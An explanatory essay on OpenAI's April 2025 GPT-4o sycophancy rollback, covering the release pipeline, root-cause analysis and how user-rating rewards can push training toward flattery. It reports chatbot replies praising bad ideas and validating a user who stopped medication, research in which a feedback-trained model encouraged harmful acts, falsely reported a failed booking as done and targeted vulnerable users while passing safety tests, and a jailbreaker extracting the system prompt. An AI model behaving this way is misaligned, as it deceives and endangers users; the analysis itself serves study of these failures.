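# OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025: how far the company traced the causes and what it changed

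## The April 2025 update and how ChatGPT's models were trained and released

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Over the following weekend users posted screenshots of the chatbot praising hopeless ideas and agreeing with alarming ones. OpenAI began withdrawing the version that Monday. It then published two explanations, a short one on 29 April and a much longer one on 2 May. According to the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

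### What sycophancy means here

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. OpenAI already had a written rule against it two weeks before the update. The 11 April edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". The section states that the assistant's job is to help people, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

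Under this section, the substance of a factual answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and the assistant should offer constructive criticism on matters of taste. In one example, a haiku about a McDonald's meal in a hotel room doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI marks a warm reply as a violation because it never mentions the syllables. But the company admitted in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so some gap between rule and product was normal.

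The April replies fell far short of the standard. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In a blog post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison reproduced his favourite example from Reddit. ChatGPT's reply to a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" included the line "It's not just smart — it's genius".

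In another screenshot, an X user who comments on AI safety told the chatbot that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes the reply at length, including the line "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The user had made up the message as a test, but the reply shows how the model would respond to someone who sent such a message in earnest.

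People posted these replies because they were bad, so the screenshots don't show how common such replies were. OpenAI accepted that the problem went beyond compliments. In its 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company listed "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions" among the effects, and said that these could raise safety concerns.

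### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It announced the update in a single paragraph of its *Model Release Notes*, which mentioned better timing in saving memories (details about a user that ChatGPT carries between conversations), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model "more proactive". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) asked which objective tests could measure that claim.

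Altman admitted very early that the model "glazes too much" (slang for praising someone lavishly) and promised a fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which began as a news item on Saturday 26 April, already reported both the admission and the promise.

Complaints grew through the weekend. Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for about 72 hours during the leadership crisis of November 2023, warned that companies were tuning their models to be people pleasers. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote about the risk of manipulation. OpenAI's staff watched early usage and user feedback over the two days, and the company said that by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they expected. Late that day Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

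OpenAI made its first fix late on Sunday night, 27 April, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives with every conversation. A company can rewrite these in minutes without retraining the model. OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a well-known jailbreaker (someone who tricks models into breaking their rules) had extracted the text from before and after the edit, and Willison (2025) compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The edit replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to "be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

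For a day or so, the system message seemed to explain the whole problem. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found "an antidote". Willison later added a correction to his page, saying OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" phrase did not cause the problem and that the edit was a stopgap while the company replaced the model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how companies train language models, made the same point in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). The update was a new set of weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and editing the system message does not change them.

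On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began a full rollback to a version of GPT-4o from late March. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the older model first, overnight, and Altman said on 29 April that paying users would have it later that day. Lambert estimates that the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

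OpenAI published its first explanation late on 29 April and its second on Friday 2 May. Joanne Jang, then the company's head of model behaviour, also took questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that she told users system prompts were too blunt a tool for something like disagreeing gracefully, and that the company was relying more on changes made during training.

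### How OpenAI built an update

Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from that second post. OpenAI calls its regular revisions of ChatGPT's models "mainline updates", and by its count it had released five major ones for GPT-4o since May 2024, focused on personality and helpfulness. The name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, even though an update could make the model noticeably different to users overnight.

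Each update involves new post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The base model has learned to continue text of all kinds but has not specifically learned to answer questions well. OpenAI described two stages of post-training.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models.

The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own answers:

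1. The system gives the model a prompt, and the model writes several responses.
2. Reward signals score each response. A reward signal is any source of such scores.
3. The system adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

This process repeats over a very large number of prompts. The scores often come from a second model, called a reward model. In the textbook version, as Lambert explains, developers train the reward model on pairs of answers in which somebody has chosen one and rejected the other, and it learns to predict how likely a new answer is to be chosen.

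OpenAI uses several signals at once. The questions it wants them to cover include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The April update added one from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With several signals, somebody has to decide how much each one counts. In the simplest arrangement, training pushes up a weighted total,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

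where each r is the score from one signal and each w is its weight. OpenAI gave no formula in either post, and its real method may well be more complicated. But it did write that the set of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the behaviour that comes out at the end, and the formula makes it easy to see why the word "relative" matters. Doubling one weight ranks the possible answers in exactly the same order as halving all the others. Nobody can turn one signal up without turning the rest down.

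An update also combines many small changes. Teams at OpenAI test possible changes to the training process separately, then combine the ones they like into a single model. For the April update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently, to improve its science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The version they eventually chose was called HH internally.

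### The checks before release

A finished candidate then went through four kinds of check.

Offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of prompts before users see it. OpenAI's evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. These tests are easy to repeat and make it easy to compare versions, but they can only measure what their designers thought to include in the prompts.

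For that reason OpenAI also has its own experts spend significant time talking to each new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check". The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly, and they look for problems that the automated tests could miss. OpenAI acknowledged that "judgment and taste" play a role in this. A team named Model Behavior does the work, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries credit it with changing ChatGPT's voice over the years from that of a cautious robot to that of a warm friend. In April some of these testers had doubts about the new model.

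OpenAI runs safety evaluations to check whether a model meets its safety bar. These deal mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tests answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. Models at the frontier of capability are also tested for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and undergo red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses. OpenAI also red-teams products that introduce new risks. Nothing in the post indicates that the April update, a revision of a year-old model, went through either severe-risk testing or red teaming.

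The last check is an A/B test. OpenAI gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use with everyone else's. It did not disclose how many people took part in the April test or how long it ran. Lambert guesses that all the checks together produce on the order of hundreds of separate measurements.

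Of these checks, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a bad result could by itself stop a launch. The company had some tests for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to hold back a release. It is unclear from the wording whether a poor result on the suicide and health questions would have stopped a launch. People at OpenAI weighed the offline scores, expert impressions and A/B results when deciding whether to launch, and none of these could stop a launch by itself.

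OpenAI lists the vibe check before the A/B test, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries place it afterwards, as a final step once HH had already come out ahead with users. The two accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI presented its list as categories of evaluation, and experts who spend that long with a model could easily have been testing it both before and during the user trial. If the reporters' order is right, though, the testers were judging a model that had already done well with users, which would have made any objections harder to argue.

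### Two posts, two receptions

The 2 May post is about four times as long as the 29 April post, and most of the added length is detail about process. In the first post, OpenAI admitted that it "fell short" and had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised better training techniques, more testing and more user control over ChatGPT's personality. It did not explain how it trains updates or what checks this one had passed. The second post describes the whole pipeline above, tentatively explains the training fault, gives the reasoning behind the decision to launch, and lists changes to the release process. Willison called the first post "relatively thin" and thought the most notable thing about it was that it appeared on OpenAI's site at all. Two days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Willison was "delighted" with the second post's "much more in-depth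 explanation", which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", the report engineers write after a service goes down.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), found OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin" and the second far better than nothing, but he wanted more information and doubted that the company had drawn general enough lessons. He also collected responses from two former employees, Ryan Lowe and Steven Adler, who both welcomed the second post. Lambert praised it most and expected people to cite it as one of the best summaries of how a leading AI company decides to release a model. By the end of July, four former US government technologists were complaining in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) that OpenAI had still published only high-level summaries of its fixes, with no technical details and no arrangement for outsiders to verify them.

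## What counts as a root cause and as double-loop learning

OpenAI's two posts had a mixed reception, partly because readers disagreed about how far back an explanation of a failure should go. Accident investigators and hospital safety specialists have debated this question for decades in work on root-cause analysis, and much of what they learned should also apply to a software company. The organisational theorist Chris Argyris studied the related question of whether an organisation that has found its error goes on to question the goals behind it.

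### Three kinds of cause and a test

Engineers at NASA used "root cause" in so many senses that the agency's safety office tried to standardise the term in July 2003. The definitions in NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) run roughly as follows:

- A proximate cause is an event or condition immediately before the failure that directly produced it. Without it, the failure would not have happened.
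- A root cause is one of several factors, usually further back, that created or contributed to the proximate cause. Without it, the failure would not have happened either. NASA expects root causes to be organisational, such as budgets, staffing, policies and management decisions.
- A contributing cause (NASA writes "contributing factor") may have helped the failure along, but removing it would not by itself have prevented the failure.

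All three definitions depend on a counterfactual test. The investigator draws a tree with the failure at the top and every possible cause beneath it, then asks, for each item, whether correcting it would have prevented the failure. If so, the item is a cause; otherwise the investigator removes it from the tree or keeps it in a dotted box as a contributing factor.

NASA's example is a blown fuse that puts out the lights. Someone can replace the fuse, or go one step back and repair the wire that shorted. But suppose nobody maintained the wiring because the maintenance budget was too small. Other circuits will then fail in the same way, even after this one is repaired. A root cause is therefore one whose removal would have prevented both this failure and others like it. Preventing the short would have prevented only this failure, while an adequate budget would have prevented the others too,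 so the inadequate budget is the root cause.

The test is harder to use than it looks, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the suspected cause. NASA allows investigators to call a cause "probable" when they have more evidence for it than against it. Overlapping causes are also a problem. If either of two faults would have put out the lights on its own, removing just one leaves the room dark, so neither passes the test, even though together they explain the outage. By contrast, if three inspectors in a row missed a defect that any one of them could have stopped, each miss passes the test, and an investigator who finds only one has found a real cause but overlooked two more.

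An investigation also needs a rule for when to stop asking why. NASA tells investigators to continue until they reach organisational factors, run out of data, or find a problem that neither the agency nor its contractors can correct. The last condition is sensible for anyone who has to write recommendations, but it also gives an organisation an acceptable reason to stop early, because the organisation usually decides what it can correct.

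### The five whys and what goes wrong with them

A popular shortcut for finding a root cause is to ask "why?" five times. The method comes from Toyota's production system, whose architect, Taiichi Ohno, summed it up as "Five whys equal one how", meaning that asking the question often enough leads to the solution. In *The problem with '5 whys'*, Card (2016) argues that hospitals should stop using the method to investigate accidents.

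Card shows that the Washington Monument story, which teachers like to use to illustrate the five whys method, is mostly wrong. In the story, the stone was deteriorating because staff used harsh chemicals to clean off pigeon droppings. The pigeons came for spiders, the spiders came for midges, and the midges came because the monument's lights were the first to go on at night. The solution was to turn the lights on an hour later. In fact, the building was the Lincoln Memorial, pigeons weren't an issue, and the damage came from the plain water staff used to wash off midges that had flown into the walls. Delaying the lights did cut the midges by about 85%, but tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the lights went back to their earlier schedule. The chain of whys led to a cause that somebody could remove, but it didn't account for the monument's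 purpose.

Card's main example is a nurse giving medicine to the wrong patient. One team might find that nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, because the printer was broken, because a label had jammed, because the printer was badly designed. Another team could start from the same missing wristband and end at a purchasing department that didn't regard printers as safety-critical. A third could begin with two patients with similar names in one room and work back through a nursing shortage and a norovirus outbreak to a culture of "just get the job done". All three chains are reasonable, but the first leads to a new printer, the second to a new purchasing process and the third to a change of culture. Card's full tree for the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. A team that went through the five whys once would find one root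 cause, or possibly two, which is under 3% of the total.

The number five is arbitrary too. In the second chain, the team reaches the purchasing department partly because it skipped an early question, which left more whys for the end.

Card also rejects the assumption that the deepest cause is the best one to fix. If a hospital could make it physically impossible to give medicine without checking the wristband, the printer and the purchasing department would no longer matter for this kind of error. Changing the hospital's culture would affect almost all of its safety problems, but it would be much more expensive and difficult. Because of this trade-off, fixing only the proximate cause is not always a failing.

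The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), a guide to hospital investigations by a panel of US specialists, keeps the method as an optional tool, as long as the team doesn't stop at one contributing factor. That seems fair, since most of the damage comes from following a single chain of causes rather than from asking why.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) lists eight faults in how hospitals use root-cause analysis. The first is the name, which implies that there is one root cause to find. Several others concern the investigators, who are usually local teams working to a deadline (60 days in Britain, 45 in the United States) inside the organisation where the accident happened. They also have to get along with their colleagues and managers, so they may stop at what Peerally and colleagues call "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves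 out the organisation's deeper politics and anything beyond its remit or capacity.

Hindsight also distorts investigations. Once investigators know the outcome, they tend to notice the warnings that proved right and overlook equally strong ones that came to nothing. A decision that was merely unlucky can then look reckless. The best protection is probably to reconstruct what people knew at the time and ask how often they had heard similar warnings before.

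These complaints have had limited effect. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a 2025 review of investigations in community mental health services, found that root-cause analysis was still the dominant approach and was still criticized mainly for oversimplifying causation.

### Columbia, from the foam to the budget

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. After lift-off, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank, hit the left wing and breached its heat protection. The breach is the proximate cause and easily passes the first half of the test. An engineer could respond by stopping the foam from coming off.

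The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) spent seven months on the accident and kept asking why it happened. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years. With each safe landing, the strikes looked more like a routine maintenance problem, so NASA kept flying without a proper engineering case that they were harmless. On this flight, the launch video showed a strike unlike any managers had seen, but they decided it was a maintenance problem well before any analysis had begun. They refused to get pictures of the damage in orbit because they saw no need for them. That refusal was a cause in NASA's strict sense only if someone could have repaired the wing or rescued the crew. The managers had assumed, without studying it, that nothing could be done.

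Further back in the chain of causes, the safety staff who should have objected stayed quiet, and their offices relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Managers were also under intense pressure to deliver Node 2, a part of the International Space Station, by a date that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called artificial. *Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of the Board's 2003 report, traces that pressure to money and politics. The shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA had lost its strongest political argument when the Cold War ended, yet it kept its ambitions and tried to meet them by becoming more efficient. The Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told PBS that the programme had come to emphasise "cost and schedule and things like that".

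The Board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It complained that many investigations find the broken part, connect it to the nearest person who made a mistake, and stop. The organisation then fixes the part, retrains or replaces the person, and believes it has solved the problem.

The evidence gets weaker with each step back from the accident. Investigators can examine wreckage and video of a foam strike, but they can't rerun the 1990s with a larger shuttle budget to see whether Columbia survives. Instead, the Board could point to the 1986 explosion of the shuttle Challenger, which had involved many of the same practices. Such repetition is good evidence for a root cause, since a root cause should by definition produce more than one failure. It's weaker evidence about how much each factor contributed, so "as much as the foam" is a judgement rather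 than a measurement.

Tracing causes further back also becomes less useful. The end of the Cold War may well belong on the causal tree for the Columbia accident, but no recommendation could undo it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board directed most of its organisational advice one level higher, at who controls safety decisions. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the Board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before flying again. The Board included the other 14 because it didn't trust "renewed post-accident vigilance" to last more than a few years.

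### Why some fixes are stronger than others

Vigilance is a weak fix because people have to remember to be vigilant. Safety engineers have long ranked corrective actions on this basis. In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs produced a ranking for hospitals called the action hierarchy, modelled on a scheme that other industries had used for decades to protect workers. Actions near the top change the equipment or the process so that safety depends less on memory or attention. The clearest example is a forcing function, a design that makes the wrong action impossible, such as a drip connector that won't fit any other machine.

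The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) applies the hierarchy to the case of a patient who slid off a chair in the shower. The table shows the toolkit's three possible fixes beside the general types of action that the National Patient Safety Foundation lists at each level.

| Strength | Typical actions | After the fall in the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Forcing functions, physical redesign, simpler processes, visible involvement by leaders | Require a shower chair with secure straps |
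| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, more staff, independent repeat calculations | Identify patients at risk of falling and give them extra help |
| Weaker | Training, warnings, new policies, double checks | Retrain nurses in the showering procedure |

Some of the ratings are debatable. The guide counts visible involvement by leaders as a stronger action, though it can fade as quickly as the effects of training. It rates having two nurses calculate a dose independently as an intermediate action, but having one nurse review another's calculation as a weak one. The guide doesn't explain the difference, but a reviewer who has already seen an answer is presumably more likely to accept it.

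The National Patient Safety Foundation rejects "human error" as a root cause because if a well-trained person made a mistake in ordinary conditions, someone else can make it again. It asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action from every review. It accepts that weak actions may be necessary, or useful as a stopgap, but doesn't expect them to be enough on their own. Hospitals often fall short of this standard. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) cites research by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that training and policy reinforcement were the most common results of a root-cause analysis.

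In a case described by Peerally and colleagues, a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's personal responsibility for choosing the lens, ran training, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. None of these measures kept a second lens out of the room, although the investigators had named its presence as a cause. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens in another patient. One recurrence is weak evidence of how often such errors recur, but the diagnosis had been reasonably good and the hospital had mostly chosen fixes from the bottom of the hierarchy.

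The strength of a fix doesn't depend on how deep a cause it addresses. The strapped shower chair is a strong fix for a proximate cause, while a memo urging everyone to put safety before the schedule would be a weak fix for a root cause.

An organisation also has to find out whether a fix worked. The National Patient Safety Foundation distinguishes process measures, which confirm that someone carried out the action, from outcome measures, which show whether it helped. For a device meant to get staff to use hand gel, a process measure might be 95% compliance in 100 observed patient encounters, and an outcome measure a 20% drop in infections passed on by staff. The foundation's guide recommends that one named person, not a committee, be responsible for each action. Peerally and colleagues report estimates that hospitals implement only 45% to 70% of the actions they decide on.

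### Single-loop and double-loop learning

A company could do all of this well and still pursue the wrong goal. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982; first published in 1977) illustrates this with a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 °F turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it's too warm, without evaluating the setting itself. Argyris calls this single-loop learning. If the thermostat could also check whether 68 °F was the right temperature, that would be double-loop learning.

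In an organisation, the setting corresponds to what Argyris and the philosopher Donald Schön called a governing variable, which is a goal or value that people try to keep satisfied and that limits which actions they consider. They developed the theory together and applied it most fully to organisations in their book *Organizational Learning* (1978). Single-loop learning corrects an error without changing the governing variables, while double-loop learning corrects it by changing them.

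Most organisational learning is single-loop, and that is enough for most errors. A broken thermostat, for example, can be repaired without reconsidering the temperature it is set to. Argyris worries about errors that come from an organisation's policies themselves, because the usual checks can't catch them. He classes quality controls, and even audits of quality controls, as single-loop because they exist to keep performance within existing policy.

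Argyris gives the example of a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals, so that one person's gain was another's loss. Most of them insisted that a clearer organisational structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. He doubted it but helped them get the technical advice. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones remained, hidden inside the new financial system. The managers who had been most opposed to discussing the rivalry admitted that people were now less likely to be able to deal with it.

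Goals are hard to identify from the outside because people don't always act on the ones they state. Argyris calls the principles people say they follow their espoused theory, and the principles that govern their behaviour their theory-in-use. People are often unaware that the two differ, so the gap needn't involve lying. For example, in its first briefings to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA described a cautious culture in which any employee could halt an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the board found safety staff who often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis.

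Defensive routines, Argyris's term for habits that protect people from embarrassment or threat and so stop them from finding out what caused it, help to maintain the gap. In the 1977 paper, subordinates who fear blame withhold bad news from managers or doctor it, and managers respond with tighter monitoring, which makes the subordinates more fearful. Quality-control units hide their own failures for similar reasons.

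One difficulty in applying the theory is that goals come in layers. The launch date is a goal to an engineer preparing a shuttle, but to NASA's leaders it's a means of finishing the space station, which is itself a means of keeping a human space programme alive. Almost any change looks like double-loop learning to people lower in the organisation and single-loop learning to people higher up, so the label is informative only if one says which goal was in question.

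### A deep analysis that left the goal in place

The history of the space shuttle shows that identifying a goal as a cause of a failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will change the goal. After the Challenger disaster, the Rogers Commission, a presidential inquiry, reported in June 1986 that a rubber seal in a booster joint had failed. It also found that managers had required a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe, that the safety system had been "silent", and that reliance on the shuttle had put NASA under "relentless pressure" to fly more often. It told NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources.

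NASA took 32 months to redesign the joint and fly again. It moved control of the programme to headquarters and set up a safety office, but did not give it the direct authority over safety that the Commission had recommended. Some goals also changed, as President Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites and the agency stopped describing the shuttle as operational in the way an airliner is.

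The launch schedule largely survived, though. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA kept planning as if it could have a shuttle ready on or near any date it set, and the space station later tied it even more tightly to those dates. In 2001 a senior NASA official told a hearing that five-minute launch windows were becoming routine. Both the schedule pressure and the silent safety programme had returned by the time of the Columbia accident.

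In Argyris's terms, the Rogers Commission had identified a governing variable, and NASA responded mainly with single-loop corrections that left it unchanged. NASA wasn't entirely at fault, because Congress and the White House controlled its budget, and it might have lost its funding if it flew less. The case suggests that decisions made years after a failure, when the old goal again competes with something else, are better evidence of double-loop learning than a report written just afterwards, which shows what the organisation is willing to say.

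### Questions for OpenAI's account

Applied to the April 2025 update, these ideas lead to five sets of questions:

- Would removing each cause that OpenAI named have prevented this release, and would it have prevented other kinds of harmful behaviour that please users? Did the company test this, by retraining without the suspected change for instance, or did it infer the cause afterwards?
- Did OpenAI follow several chains, through training, testing and the decision to launch, or settle on one? Where did it stop, given that it was investigating itself?
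- What did the people who approved the launch know at the time, and how unusual were the warnings they had?
- How strong are the corrective actions? Can a manager in a hurry still overrule them, and did OpenAI publish anything to show that they worked?
- Did the company reconsider how much it wants users to like and keep using ChatGPT, or did it add checks around that goal? Do its later releases match what it said in May 2025?

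## The training explanation: user ratings as a reward

OpenAI explained the training fault in two short paragraphs of its 2 May post. The April update combined several candidate improvements, meant "to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others", and each had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

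OpenAI described only one of the changes in any detail, the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered the signal useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It believed the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which until then "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It gave no reason for suspecting the fresher data.

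In its simpler explanation of 29 April, OpenAI gave a single cause, too much focus on short-term feedback, and admitted that it had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The two posts also differ on how new the ratings were. In the first, OpenAI described them as a routine way to teach its models to apply the Model Spec. Three days later it called them an "additional" signal introduced in this update. Both can be true if the company had previously used ratings less directly, for instance to choose training examples, and first used them to score answers in this update. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have done this before.

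Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a third version, from inside the company. The teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in a war room on Monday 28 April and went through what had gone into HH. They concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This is closer to the first post than to the second, with a single cause, no hedging and no mention of memory or data. It is also ambiguous, since "weight" could mean the weight of a reward signal or training more often on conversations that users had liked.

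According to all three accounts, OpenAI gave users' approval too much influence, but they differ on whether that was enough to cause the sycophancy by itself. If it was, the company can fix the problem by giving user ratings less weight, but if several changes that were harmless separately became harmful together, it has to test them in combination, which is much more work.

### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

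A thumbs-up records one user's reaction to one answer, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training, most of which no user ever sees. OpenAI did not explain how it turned thumbs-ups into those scores, but Meta, which runs a rival chatbot, has published a method for the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can leave on an answer. They collected a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the probability that a new answer would get one. In normal use people leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, often to close a conversation warmly, so the reward model learns from an unusual sample of the chatbot's answers.

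The new reward then has to share the training with the old ones. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose there are only two signals, the primary one and a prediction of users' ratings, and someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the two answers earn:

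candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The totals are equal when w is one third. Below that, training favours candour, and above it, flattery.

Suppose two teams each propose a change that moves 0.2 of the weight from the primary signal to user ratings. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. With both, ratings carry 0.4 of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

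Training can turn a margin as small as 0.04 into a large change in a chatbot's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard idealised formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this formula, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βR), where R is the answer's total reward and β measures how hard training pushes for reward, and then rescales the results to add up to one. The table applies the formula to the invented example, with an invented β of 50 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer.

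| Share of weight on ratings | Candid total | Flattering total | Chance of flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 88% |

The first change barely affects the model's behaviour, but the second reverses it, even though both are the same size. OpenAI may have had something like this in mind when it wrote about tipping the scales. The behaviour also reverses if the primary signal keeps a weight of 1 and user ratings are added with a weight above 0.5.

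The example depends on the generous assumption that the second change also shifts weight towards approval. Memory and fresher data aren't reward signals, and OpenAI didn't explain how either could weaken one.

Memory could plausibly also have made things worse by giving the model facts about the user, and so more to agree with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with claims they should have challenged, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. The profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so the figures don't predict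 rates in real use, but they suggest a broader effect than OpenAI had evidence for in May 2025. However, this effect arises when the model answers and can occur without any change to the rewards in training.

### Why approval tends to reward agreement

Researchers had warned about using approval as a training signal well before April 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive. But any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about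 6%, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

The same researchers tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared its scores for a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake and a bare correction. The endorsement scored higher 95% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts and compared it with a correction that gave no reasons. When the correction included reasons, it usually scored higher, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Optimising against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

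Sharma and colleagues also asked people to judge such pairs. They used crowdworkers who did not hold the misconception, expecting this to make the feedback more reliable. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings instead come from the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who believes a mistake will tend to rate the correction lower. They did not test this, but if they are right, thumbs data would be a worse source of reward than the paid comparisons in most published research.

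Training a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce behaviour much more harmful than flattery, at least in simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a small Llama model on such ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted to hear that. It also learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In one version of the therapy experiment, where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and behaved properly with everyone else.

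Williams and colleagues specified how these simulated users would respond to harmful answers, and they accept that the simulated users don't represent real users in every setting. The study therefore shows what behaviour reinforcement learning can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are. It also bears on OpenAI's claim that another signal had been restraining sycophancy. Mixing safety data into the training as a counterweight did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. The retrained models also often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests.

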